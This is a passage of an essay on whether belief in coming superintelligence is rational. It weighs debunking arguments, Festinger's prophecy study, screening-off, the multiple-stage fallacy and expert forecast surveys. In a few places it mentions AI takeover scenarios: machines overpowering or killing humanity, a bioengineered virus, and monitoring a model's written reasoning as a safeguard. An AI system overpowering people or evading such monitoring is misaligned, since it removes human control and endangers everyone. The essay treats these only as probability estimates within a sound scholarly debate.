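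Belief in superintelligence does resemble religion in one way that matters, which is that it is hard to test. Cegłowski calls worry about AI "string theory for computer programmers", because it is fun to think about and no experiment can check it. MIRI agreed in 2017 that the difficulty of testing such predictions was a huge problem. People who can't test a belief can hold a false one for a very long time, as has happened in religions and some academic fields. The resemblance has since weakened for claims about the arrival of superintelligence, because anyone can check a forecast of next year's models against the models once they are released. It is still strong for claims about what a superintelligence would want.

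### "You only believe that because you fear death"

Other critics offer a debunking argument, which holds that a belief is unjustified because its causes have nothing to do with whether it is true. They argue that people believe in a coming superintelligence because they fear death, hope for a better world and want their lives to matter, and that people would feel all this whether or not anyone was about to build one.

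Explaining a belief doesn't always undermine it. In *You just believe that because*, the philosopher Roger White (2010) gives the example of believing that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. He points out that the memory helps to cause his belief and is also a good reason for it.

The harder cases involve beliefs whose causes are not reasons to hold them. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) begins with the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961, more or less on a whim. He later noticed that Oxford students of his generation tended to accept a certain distinction between truths of meaning, such as "bachelors are unmarried", and truths about the world, while Harvard students tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen seemed to accept the distinction because he had gone to Oxford,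 which is no reason to think it sound. But schooling and upbringing influence almost everything people believe, so if every such influence were grounds for giving up a belief, people would have to give up nearly all of their beliefs.

Katia Vavova uses a thought experiment to separate the harmful influences from the harmless ones. You watch a video, read some data on whether pets help chronically ill old people, find the data overwhelming and buy your grandmother a puppy. The experimenters then write to say that half the participants saw a video with hidden cues that primed them to read the data a particular way, and that they can't tell you which half you were in. You can't reason that pets obviously help and so you must have been in the half that wasn't primed, because that relies on your judgement of the data, which is now in doubt.

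Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief or the arguments for it. She rejects the stricter rule that people need independent reason to think they are *not* mistaken. White had objected that such a rule leads to scepticism about nearly everything, since nobody can check all their beliefs without relying on some of them.

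A critic therefore has to show that hope or fear probably distorted a believer's judgement, not just that it could have. This is easy to show for some people, such as Kurzweil, whose certainty that his dead father will be back is a reason to distrust him about resurrection. Vavova also mentions a "guru effect", in which students absorb the views of a charismatic teacher. Someone who became convinced while living among Yudkowsky's admirers, and who has never talked to a good critic, should take seriously the possibility that they absorbed the belief this way. That reason for doubt doesn't apply to a civil servant who became convinced by reading METR's reports at her desk.

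A successful debunking argument removes support for a belief without showing that the belief is false. Suppose the data on pets, properly read, justify 90% confidence, but a primed reader learns nothing from them and should stay at her original 50%. On the simplest calculation, a reader with an even chance of having been primed should average the two and settle at 70%. Similarly, suppose a believer gave superintelligence by 2040 a 5% chance before she heard any arguments, and now gives it 60%. If she decides there is an even chance that enthusiasm carried her away, she should come down to about 33%. If she were certain of it, she would return to 5%.

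She may also have reasons that her enthusiasm didn't influence. The puppy's owner can show the same data to a friend who didn't watch the video, and if he finds them compelling too, it no longer matters much which video she saw. A believer can likewise ask people who have no wish to live for ever how they judge the evidence, or look at measurements. METR's concern about dangerous AI might affect which tasks it chooses, but not whether a program that a model wrote passes its tests. A debunking argument succeeds completely only if the believer has no such reasons.

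### The genetic fallacy

Some people dismiss superintelligence as the Rapture for programmers without even offering a psychological explanation for the belief. This is the genetic fallacy, which treats a claim's origin as proof that it is false (or true). The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring shape of benzene came to him in a dream of a snake biting its own tail. Dreams are an unreliable source of chemistry, but experiments that didn't depend on his dream have shown that benzene is a ring.

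The origin of a belief can still be a good reason to give it up. Vavova imagines learning that somebody hypnotised her into believing that Portland is the capital of Maine. She should doubt it at once. She would commit the fallacy only if she took the hypnosis as proof that the capital is somewhere else. (It is, but she needs an atlas to find that out.)

A claim's origins matter most when nothing else supports it. In *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, Alexander could fairly explain away the Saudi plan for Neom because the government's announcement was the only reason to take it seriously. An AI executive's unsupported statement that superintelligence is two years away deserves the same treatment, but Davidson's calculation doesn't, because a reader can check it without knowing anything about Davidson.

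### How much evidence is a devoted following?

A religion-like following can still be evidence against a claim of superintelligence, without disproving it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that such a movement would form in 60% of the worlds where the claim is false and 40% of those where it is true, giving a likelihood ratio of 40/60, or 2/3. If the claim starts with a 20% probability, it is true in 200 of 1,000 imagined worlds, 80 of which have the movement, and false in 800, of which 480 have it. The claim is therefore true in 80 of the 560 worlds with a movement, so observing one lowers its probability from 20% to about 14%.

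The table keeps the 60% fixed and varies how often a true claim would attract such a movement.

| Movement forms if the claim is true | Likelihood ratio | A 20% probability falls to |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.92 | 19% |
| 40% | 0.67 | 14% |
| 20% | 0.33 | 8% |
| 2.4% | 0.04 | 1% |

A critic who thinks the resemblance alone lowers the claim's probability from 20% to 1% must believe that a true claim of this importance would hardly ever attract devotees. That is hard to believe, because people get excited about momentous things whether or not they are real.

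Spaceflight did attract devotees. The Russian librarian Nikolai Fedorov taught in the nineteenth century that humanity's common task was to raise all the dead, and that people would have to settle other planets to make room for them. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who met Fedorov as a teenager, published the basic equation of rocket flight in 1903. Jack Parsons, who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, practised ritual magic as a follower of the occultist Aleister Crowley. Rockets have since carried people to the moon, although Fedorov's hope of raising the dead has not been fulfilled. A single hand-picked example can't establish the ratio, and nobody has counted how often momentous true claims attract this kind of following. But a ratio close to 1 seems at least as reasonable as 2/3.

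The ratio should be lower for details that match religion and that the technology gives no reason to expect. Someone who reasoned only from trends in computing would be unlikely to conclude that machines will bring back his dead father. For that promise a ratio of one-sixth might be fair, which would reduce a probability of 20% to 4%. This reduction would barely affect the probability that somebody will build a superintelligence.

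The ratio would also be lower if only devotees believed the claim, because other people should notice if something so large were coming. This counted against Moravec, since many people at his own institute had never discussed his claims. The objection is weaker now that senators propose to ban superintelligence, though they may have got the idea from the devotees.

### Medicine also promises to heal the sick

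MIRI answered the comparison with religion by pointing out that medical science and religion both promise to heal the sick, but medicine can do it. Telling them apart requires looking at the arguments and the results. MIRI says a good argument is more likely to work if its conclusion is true. But if the plant breeder Norman Borlaug had predicted that he would save a billion lives, he would have sounded like a messiah whether or not his wheat could save them.

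MIRI also denies that spending on the problem should depend on the temperament of believers. Nobody would base the nuclear security budget on how impressive they found Leó Szilárd, the physicist who conceived of the chain reaction.

The reply is sound, but its standard is hard for forecasters to meet. Doctors had arguments for centuries before they had many results, and some very learned arguments led them to bleed their patients. An observer in 1700 could have compared the cures of physicians and priests and reasonably trusted neither. In 2017, forecasters of superintelligence were in a similar position, with arguments and few results. They now have results about what AI can do, but none from a superintelligence.

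Alchemy is another example, which Cegłowski uses to make a different point. Alchemists, whom many people regard as mystics, tried for centuries to turn base metals into gold. Physicists can now do it, though the gold is radioactive. The alchemists' mysticism therefore didn't show that the goal was impossible. But a sceptic in 1650 who looked at their arguments and results would have been right not to fund them.

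### The psychology of disbelief

Sceptics have motives too. The belief that no machine will surpass us is comforting, because it lets people keep their career plans and worry less. For a long time, scientists also risked looking foolish if they discussed superintelligence in public, and could gain a reputation for good sense by ridiculing it. And most people expect next year to be like this year out of habit.

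In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, Ballantyne (2015) examines whether we can rationally keep our beliefs by attributing bias to those who disagree. The difficulty is that we may be biased too. In 2002 the psychologist Emily Pronin and two colleagues found that people rated themselves as less prone to a range of biases than the average American. Someone who easily finds reasons besides the evidence why others believe in superintelligence, but finds none for his own disbelief, has probably not looked very hard for them.

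These motives don't cancel out exactly. An employee with shares in an AI company has a stronger incentive to believe in its future than most sceptics have to doubt it, but a critic who has built a career on calling AI hype also has a strong incentive to keep doubting. On Vavova's view, each should revise their belief according to how much the motive has probably distorted their judgement, which will differ from person to person.

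### What happens when a prophecy fails?

Cegłowski says that claims of superintelligence appeal to religious instincts, so "once they take hold they are hard to uproot". Observers can check this by watching what believers do when a forecast fails.

The usual picture of how believers behave comes from *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and several paid observers joined Dorothy Martin's followers by pretending to believe. Martin had promised that flying saucers would rescue the group the day before a flood, and she repeatedly told everyone to rush outside to meet them. Early on 21 December, she received a message that the flood had been called off because the group had spread so much light. According to the book, people who had shunned new recruits now eagerly called the press, and most kept their belief. Dawson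 also describes a faithful core that tried even harder to convince others. Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, which people may relieve by explaining away the facts.

In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) used newly unsealed archives to argue that the book's central claims were false and that its authors knew it. The group had been seeking converts well before the flood was due. Charles Laughead, one of Martin's two most important followers, had sent out two press releases, and he lost his job as a university doctor after trying to convert student patients. After the prophecy failed, Martin recanted and the group dissolved. The researchers had also interfered with the group by fabricating psychic messages, and Riecken, who posed as a spiritual authority, later admitted he had "precipitated" the climactic events.

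Thomas Kelly adds that later researchers generally failed to find the same effect. One study of Pentecostals who had expected a catastrophe found neither lasting conviction nor more preaching, and two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed predictions reduced their recruiting. In another article, *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (Kelly, 2023), he disputes the common view that religious groups generally survive such failures. Surviving groups are easier to study than defunct ones, so scholars overestimate how many survive. He found that of five groups one influential review listed as survivors, two had disintegrated immediately and a third had lost many members.

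SocraticGadfly (2025), in *Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?*, notes, quoting a news report, that not everyone thinks Kelly has overturned the older research. Some groups do survive. The Seventh-day Adventists grew out of Miller's disappointed followers and now number in the millions. Some prophets also persist when their followers become discouraged, such as the leader of a small Baha'i sect in Montana, who set twenty dates for Armageddon or lesser disasters between 1980 and 1995.

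Kelly also quotes a note in which Festinger described his father's atheism as "thoroughgoing and intolerant". The note may help explain why Festinger expected believers to be irrational, but evidence that he misreported them has to come from the archives. *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a post on LessWrong, observes that Festinger's team made a dramatic prediction of its own, which turned out to be wrong if Kelly is right. It adds that one of Yudkowsky's essays on group beliefs relied on *When Prophecy Fails*.

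If Kelly is right, critics can't assume that religious people usually cling to a belief after it fails. Believers in superintelligence who change their forecasts would then show only that they aren't dogmatic about the part they changed, not that their belief is unlike a religion.

### Do AI forecasters change their minds?

Forecasters who follow the evidence can't know in advance which way their probabilities will move. Suppose a forecaster gives a claim a 20% probability today and sees a 30% chance that next year's evidence will raise it to 40%. In the other 70% of cases, her probability must fall to about 11% on average, because otherwise 20% was the wrong figure. If her probability only ever rises, she has either had a long run of surprises or failed to count evidence against the claim.

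Dates are harder to judge, because an honest forecaster can keep postponing them. Someone who gives superintelligence a steady 5% chance of arriving each year will think it has even odds of arriving within about fourteen years. Each year that passes without it, she will move that date a year later.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, has moved its forecast dates both later and earlier. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, depicted AI systems taking over AI research in 2027. That December, the group published a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than its previous model had, mainly because the group now expected less help from AI before then. In April 2026, it moved its dates earlier again. Kurzweil, by contrast, has predicted human-level AI by 2029 since 1999, which may mean that he is stubborn or that his first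 estimate was good.

Camping moved the end of the world only after his first date had passed. The AI Futures Project changed its forecast before 2027 arrived and explained which assumptions had changed. A critic can still reply that a date is the easiest part of a prediction to give up. Martin's message at Christmas, for example, left out the flood but kept the aliens. Small changes of date therefore reveal little about whether the AI Futures Project is dogmatic. A better test would be whether it greatly lowered its probabilities if AI stopped improving for five years. AI hasn't stopped improving for that long, so nobody knows whether the group would do so.

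Yudkowsky has given up a belief more important than any predicted date, which is that a superintelligence would find the right goals by itself. Because he believed this, he co-founded the institute that became MIRI in 2000 to bring superintelligence about as soon as possible. Within a few years he had decided that it might well kill everyone unless people first worked out how to give it the right goals. He still expected superintelligence and still thought his own work was vital, so a critic can say that he kept the beliefs that flattered him. But few religious leaders conclude that the event they have been working to bring about would probably kill their followers.

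Some sceptics have changed their minds. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had spent years criticising Kurzweil's forecasts, said in 2023 that the new language models had undermined some of his own core beliefs. The prospect of machines overtaking people had frightened him for decades, even when he didn't expect it soon, so fear alone can't explain why he came to expect it.

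## May one reject an argument one cannot refute?

In his 2016 talk on Idle Words, Cegłowski argued that someone who can't find anything wrong with the case for superintelligence, but still feels she shouldn't believe it, should trust that feeling. He asked his audience to imagine that people in funny robes come to the door and say a UFO will visit the earth in two years. After an hour of questions, you are completely convinced. But they wear beads, live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and all your experience suggests that they belong to a cult. They also have a brilliant argument for ignoring your experience. Cegłowski thinks you should rely on it anyway, because the form and context of an argument can outweigh its content.

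He had learned this about himself. When he lived in Vermont he often drove home through the forest at night, listening to a radio host who interviewed conspiracy theorists. Sometimes he pulled over under a streetlight, sure that a UFO was about to abduct him.

Most of the "outside arguments" in Cegłowski's talk are about what belief in superintelligence does to people. He says it gives rich men an excuse to take over the world before a machine can, and to neglect the poor for the sake of trillions of people who don't exist yet. He remembers communist governments excusing shortages in the same way. These may be good reasons to stay away from the believers, but they have little bearing on whether somebody will build a superintelligence.

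His complaint that enthusiasts gain credibility by having outlandish ideas is more relevant. If he is right, the public will hear clever arguments for strange conclusions, whether or not those conclusions are true. MIRI disputed this, saying researchers were more interested in Bostrom's careful work than in Kurzweil's.

### Learning not to be persuaded

Cegłowski took his principle from Scott Alexander's essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). As a young man, Alexander read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around catastrophes in the solar system, and found him obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed just as obviously correct, as did the replies to them. Alexander broke out of this cycle by reading other cranks. One traced the story of Noah's flood to the fall of Atlantis, another to a change in the earth's orbit, and others to a lost Ice Age civilisation or to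 giant waves from a meteor strike. Each theory seemed practically proven, even though they couldn't all be right.

If four incompatible theories each convince you, at least three are false, so when a theory in that field convinces you, you are right at most a quarter of the time. Alexander concluded that if false arguments sound as convincing to him as true ones, he should ignore how convincing they sound and keep his prior. He now acknowledges new theories of the Bronze Age but refuses to change his mind.

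Alexander applies this rule only to carefully constructed arguments in fields he knows little about, and still trusts his own reasoning about most things. Cegłowski applies it to superintelligence, but Alexander doesn't, because he thinks AI is dangerous. The rule also applies to Cegłowski's own talk, since a listener who can't tell good arguments for superintelligence from bad ones probably can't judge the arguments against it either.

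Several readers thought Alexander had given up too easily. One had been confused about human-level AI, so she read papers and textbooks and talked to friends who did AI research until she could tell a proof from hand-waving. When she meets a strange and interesting claim, she checks Wikipedia and reads one scholarly paper, then more if she is still unsure. Another reader replied that he knew people with science PhDs who sounded just as confident and thought global warming was a hoax. A third found it easy to suspend judgement until he had read the replies, and said that in his experience of arguments about creationism, it eventually became clear who was right. Alexander answered that creationism is unusual because experts have bothered to rebut it point by point.

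### The Wright brothers and the wheat

In a January 2017 reply to Cegłowski, MIRI agreed that looking like a crank should count against someone at first. But it held that arguments screen off appearances, so once you have heard someone's arguments, their appearance adds little evidence. It gave the example of two people who both look vaguely like cranks. One expects UFOs to land in Greenland within a hundred years but can't give good reasons, while the other expects somebody to build AGI in that time and can. After hearing them both, you no longer need to count the second person's appearance against them.

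MIRI also pointed out that many people have wrongly believed they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason lost. Until December 1903, though, betting against anyone trying to fly a powered aeroplane was an excellent policy. Unlike most of the others, the Wrights had measured the lift of small wings in a wind tunnel and made hundreds of glides. A gambler who had seen those results would have had good reason to change his bet.

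MIRI also imagines the plant breeder Borlaug predicting that he will save a billion lives, and people rejecting the prediction because hardly anyone in history could credibly claim this. MIRI asks how that argument distinguishes Borlaug from anyone else. It doesn't, but no prior distinguishes between the people it applies to. If 10,000 people make such a prediction and one is right, one in 10,000 is the correct starting probability for all of them, including Borlaug. It would be a mistake to stop at that probability without examining his wheat.

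Both examples rest on MIRI's test that a useful argument works better against false claims than against true ones. "What you said implies 0 = 1" passes, because it refutes someone who says that 2 + 2 = 5 but not someone who says that 2 + 2 = 4. "You sound like a cult" is a weak argument, but it has some use, because it applies to more cults than engineering firms. MIRI accepts that people can safely dismiss every "first" when experiments do little harm, since the experiments will correct them. It thinks this habit becomes a fatal flaw when experiments could do great harm, as they could with anything that might cause human extinction.

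### When does an argument screen off appearances?

Write H for the claim, Q for the quality of the arguments and C for the cult-like appearance of the people making them. Q screens off C if

P(C | Q, H) = P(C | Q, not-H)

This means that among claims with equally good arguments, the true ones come from people in robes as often as the false ones do, so the robes have a likelihood ratio of 1. But the listener has to know Q to use this ratio, and she may know only that she feels persuaded. The table shows how much that feeling should change the probability for three imaginary listeners who start at 5%.

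| Listener | Persuaded if the claim is true | Persuaded if it is false | Likelihood ratio | 5% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good judge | 90% | 5% | 18 | 49% |
| Fair judge | 90% | 45% | 2 | 10% |
| Persuaded by nearly anything | 90% | 90% | 1 | 5% |

The last listener has learned nothing from the argument, so she should still give the robes full weight as evidence, while the good judge has much less reason to consider them. If false claims come with robes three times as often as true ones, the last listener should lower her probability that the claim is true from 5% to about 1.7%.

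Even a good judge of reasoning may depend on the speaker for facts. One of Alexander's readers observed that if you accept somebody's argument without investigating, you are trusting him to get the facts right and to leave out nothing important. You can't find an omission by inspecting the logic, but the visitors' compound and their speaking in unison may be signs that they are hiding something. Readers of METR's report on Anthropic likewise can't check the reasoning that Anthropic redacted, so it still matters who commissioned the report.

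MIRI is therefore right about people who can examine the arguments and check the facts, but Cegłowski is right about everyone else, probably including most of his audience at a web developers' conference.

### If the argument is wrong

A listener who distrusts an argument still has to decide what to believe. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg set out the calculation in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Let X be an event and A an argument about how probable it is:

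**P(X) = P(X | A sound) × P(A sound) + P(X | A unsound) × P(A unsound)**

"Probing the Improbable" considers arguments that a disaster is extremely unlikely, such as the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared would create a black hole and destroy the earth. Suppose physicists calculate a risk of one in a billion, but one in a thousand such calculations contains a serious mistake. If you would put the risk above one in a million without their calculation, most of the remaining risk comes from the chance of a mistake.

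Physicists sometimes make serious mistakes. Those who concluded in 1945 that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere were right, but in 1954 bomb designers at the same laboratory, Los Alamos, expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield about six megatons. It yielded fifteen, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would add almost nothing to the explosion.

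The formula also applies to arguments that something is likely. For example, an argument might, if sound, imply a 90% chance that superintelligence will arrive by 2040, while a listener would otherwise put the chance at 10%.

| Chance that the argument is sound | Correct probability | If she treats "unsound" as "false" |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 74% | 72% |
| 50% | 50% | 45% |
| 20% | 26% | 18% |
| 0% | 10% | 0% |

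Doubt moves her back towards her original 10%, not towards zero, as it does with a debunking argument. The same correction applies to sceptical arguments. If she is 80% sure of an argument that the chance is 0.1%, and would otherwise say 10%, her probability should be about 2%, twenty times the argument's figure.

The probability she assigns to the claim if the argument is unsound may be slightly lower than her original prior, because the failure of a claim's best advocates can be evidence against it. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, debated this with readers of his essay *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. He held that if an argument fails to convince you, you disbelieve its conclusion because of your low prior, and the argument's weakness isn't a further reason. One reader replied that if an expert wrote a whole book defending a position and it contained nothing convincing, he would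 count that against the position. Harms agreed that a weak case can count against a claim when we would expect compelling evidence if the claim were true.

The size of the effect depends on how much more likely the book would be to convince a reader if its claim were true. Suppose a leading expert's book would convince a careful reader 50% of the time if its claim were true and 20% of the time if it were false. A failure to convince then has a likelihood ratio of 50/80, which lowers a 10% credence in the claim to about 6.5%.

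### Long chains of reasoning

Cegłowski particularly distrusts people who reach "preposterous conclusions from a long chain of abstract reasoning" and feel confident in them. Arithmetic partly supports this distrust. If each step in an argument has a 95% chance of being right given the earlier ones, the chance that every step is right is about 60% for ten steps and 36% for twenty.

But a critic can also abuse this arithmetic. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and concluded that he had about a 2% chance overall. By March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave him 74%. Yudkowsky named the mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy" and said that it usually combines three errors:

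- People use the probability of each stage as it looks from the start, when they should assume that all the earlier stages have already succeeded.
- They ignore other routes to the same result.
- They avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%, so they can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages.

A simple model shows how much the first error can matter. Suppose there was a 90% chance that Trump's early lead was a fad and a 10% chance that voters really wanted him. His chance of passing each stage would be 45% in the first case and 95% in the second. Overall, his chance at the first stage is 50%, as Silver said. But his chance of passing all six is 8%, five times Silver's figure, because each success makes it less likely that his lead was a fad. After four successes, his chance of passing the last two is 68%.

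Multiplying is still correct when the later probabilities take account of the earlier stages:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

Yudkowsky nevertheless went too far in advising against reasoning in stages at all, which *Multiple stage fallacy* quotes him calling "a doomed methodology". His worst example was Jeff Kaufman's list of about thirty things that could go wrong with cryonics, which means freezing dead people in the hope that they can one day be revived. Kaufman replied that he had assumed at each stage that the earlier ones had gone well, and that the alternative routes people had suggested to him were much less likely. In the same discussion, a participant in a large forecasting tournament recalled that the best forecasters there used stages all the time.

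People also make the opposite mistakes. Van Gelder (2016), in *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, wonders whether Yudkowsky's analysis explains why people often fail to multiply the probabilities of independent events when they should. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes how listing many ways an event could happen can make it look likely. Ten independent routes to a catastrophe, each with a modest-sounding 5% chance, combine to about a 40% chance.

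### Five ways to escape catastrophe

In 2026 this became a dispute about superintelligence itself. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog had reviewed Yudkowsky's book and listed five ways humanity might escape. The table gives the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones have failed.

| Way to escape | Chance |
|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds such machines | 10% |
| Ordinary training gives the machines acceptable goals | 70% |
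| Researchers find another way to give them such goals | 70% |
| An alarming near miss makes people shut them down | 60% |
| The machines can't overpower humanity | 20% |

The chance that all five escapes fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%, which the blogger called insanely high for a risk of this kind. He knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and thought he had avoided it by assuming at each stage that the earlier escapes had failed.

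Harms replied that saying so isn't enough. For example, the Bulldog's hopes for the third stage included monitoring a machine's written reasoning and retraining it, which he had already relied on in the second. In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Harms asks why these are separate stages. Merging them would give a 91% chance that somebody solves the problem and leave the total at 2.6%. But few people would say 91% if asked directly how likely it is that somebody will solve it. If the Bulldog had started with one stage and given it the 70% he gave each, his total would have been 8.6%.

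Harms also objected to taking "the outside view on each step". His example divides the next century into years and gives each year a reasonable-sounding 99% chance of surviving superintelligence. The chance of catastrophe within the century is then 63%, a figure that comes entirely from the decision to count in years.

These objections show that the 2.6% depends heavily on how the Bulldog divided the problem, but they don't establish a particular higher figure. Harms is very pessimistic himself, yet he thinks the lowest figure an informed person could reasonably give is 5%, assuming somebody builds superintelligence. Under the same assumption, the Bulldog's figure is 2.9%.

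### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

In a 2014 essay, Karnofsky distinguished two ways of making decisions. In sequence thinking, you build one model of the question, make your best guess at each step and accept whatever follows. In cluster thinking, you consider the question from several perspectives and limit the weight of any you aren't sure about, however dramatic its conclusion.

If the UFO visitors' sequence of claims is right, preparing for the UFO matters more than your job, savings and family, so a sequence thinker who gives it even a small chance of being right may feel obliged to join them. A cluster thinker would weigh their argument alongside what she knows about groups that wear robes and live in compounds, and would decline to join. For superintelligence, she might consider Davidson's count of failed years, the record of past forecasts, the measured progress of AI models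 and the argument for an intelligence explosion, without letting any one of them settle the question.

Karnofsky preferred cluster thinking for final decisions and sequence thinking for producing new ideas. Cluster thinking protects people from a single hidden mistake, but it is harder for others to check, because the weights come from judgement and a biased person can adjust them without noticing. It can also make people slow to accept something unprecedented, though it need not stop them. In 2012 Karnofsky publicly criticised the institute that became MIRI and declined to recommend it to donors, but within a few years he regarded advanced AI as a major risk.

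### What a layperson and a specialist can do

A layperson can test how far to trust her own conviction by reading the best case for superintelligence and then the best case against it, followed by another pair in the opposite order. If she always agrees with whichever case she read last, she should disregard the arguments and stay near her prior. She can still check forecasts about next year's AI models, which takes patience more than expertise. For claims she can't check, she has to decide whose judgement to rely on.

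She can also refuse to give up her job or savings when an argument she can't assess implies that she should. She can do this without claiming to have refuted the argument, but it would be a mistake to infer that its conclusion has zero probability.

A specialist has less excuse for judging an argument by appearances, because other people rely on her to examine it. Alexander was glad that some people never learn his kind of helplessness, since only they can discover that something everybody takes for granted is wrong. If AI researchers dismiss superintelligence because its believers sound like a cult, the public will mistake this for a technical judgement.

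A specialist who finds no flaw in the argument may still suspect one, but she should say how likely she thinks it is and what she would believe if she found it. If she rejects the argument, she should say which step fails. MIRI made this easier by listing five propositions and saying that it would be much more sympathetic to Cegłowski if it stopped believing any one of them. One of the five is that self-improvement would create a very fast feedback loop, and economists are now collecting evidence about this.

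## How much weight does expert opinion deserve?

A layperson who can't check the arguments about superintelligence has to rely on people who can, and those people disagree. In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can decide which of two rival experts to trust. He listed five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other
- how many other experts agree with each of them
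- what independent assessors think of them, including through degrees and prizes
- their interests and biases
- their track records

Goldman illustrated the last kind of evidence with an eclipse. A novice can't follow an astronomer's calculations, but she can see whether the sky goes dark on the predicted day. She can't check claims about superintelligence so simply, so she has to combine weaker evidence of all five kinds.

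### Who is an expert on superintelligence?

Different claims about superintelligence call for different knowledge. Machine learning researchers know best what current systems can't do. Economists have studied whether more research effort keeps producing more progress, which matters for an intelligence explosion. Whether a machine could kill everyone with a virus is largely a question for biologists. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, a machine learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, compared making such a virus to building with Lego without instructions, when one misplaced piece makes the whole model collapse. His opinion is a good reason to doubt that route to extinction.

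Karnofsky wrote in *AI Timelines* (2021) that no field of experts studied when transformative AI would arrive. His own forecast drew on AI, neuroscience, economics, history and philosophy, and no job or credential covers them all. He thought that relying only on AI researchers would be like relying on solar-energy or oil companies to forecast climate change. AI researchers have some of the relevant knowledge, but forecasting a technology takes different skills from building it.

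Karnofsky imagined a sceptic who finds the discussion too small and inward-looking. This sceptic wants to wait until hundreds or thousands of experts have criticised one another and reached a consensus like the one on climate change. Karnofsky had some sympathy with this but replied that there may not be time to wait, that good rebuttals are more likely to appear if more people take the idea seriously, and that if everybody ignored ideas that lacked a consensus, no true idea could ever gain one. These are good reasons to study the question and prepare for the possibility, but they don't make superintelligence more probable, so the sceptic can accept all three and keep her low estimate.

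Something like a field has since appeared. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews its methods, from surveys to scenarios. The AI Futures Project regularly revises its forecasts, as in its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). The reference list of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) includes a September 2026 working paper on what to do if automated research sets off an intelligence explosion.

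AI forecasting is still a tiny field. For a pilot survey on how AI might speed up its own development, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute questioned eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten other skilled forecasters. The field is also still insular. Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky helped to run, has funded both the institute and AI Impacts. Climate science has thousands of specialists and well-tested physical laws, so its consensus deserves far more trust than any agreement among AI forecasters.

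### What the surveys found

The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI journals and conferences for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked one group when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in their 2022 survey. They asked a second group when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and that forecast did not reach 50% until 2116.

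An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the dates for tasks and for occupations should be close together, but they are 69 years apart, and Grace and colleagues don't know why. The form of the question also mattered. Researchers who named the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task put it 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave a probability for each of several fixed years implied 34 years. If such small changes moved the date by decades, few of them can have had a firm opinion about it. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* found that people have reported the date for tasks far more widely than the date for occupations, so a reader who sees only one of these numbers will usually see an early one.

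Even a machine that could do every job better than people might not greatly exceed them, so these are mostly forecasts of AGI. One question came closer to superintelligence. It asked how likely it was that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within a given time of machines first doing every task better. The median answers were 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. Combined with a 50% chance of such machines by 2047, that implies roughly a 30% chance of something like superintelligence by 2077. (The calculation is rough, because medians from different questions don't strictly multiply.)

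AI Impacts published the next survey in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), it invited 19,874 researchers, about 10% replied, and it analysed 1,580 responses. The forecast date for every task had moved to 2042, and for every occupation to 2098. Staff at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its sample. The answers also predate nearly all the evidence from 2025 and 2026.

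The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives more recent answers. In April and May 2026 the institute surveyed its panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a top-tenth professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. The median date, assuming that happens, was 2050.

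The 2050 date is conditional, though news reports can easily shorten the forecast to "experts expect AGI by 2050". The condition has about an 80% chance of being met, and the chance of AGI by 2050 if it is met is 50%, so the overall chance is about 40%. Experts put the conditional chance at 75% by 2065, which makes the overall chance by then 60%. This implies even odds of AGI by the late 2050s. The panel is also predicting what its own members will say. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which launched the panel, had to be corrected after critics pointed out that one of its questions had this feature.

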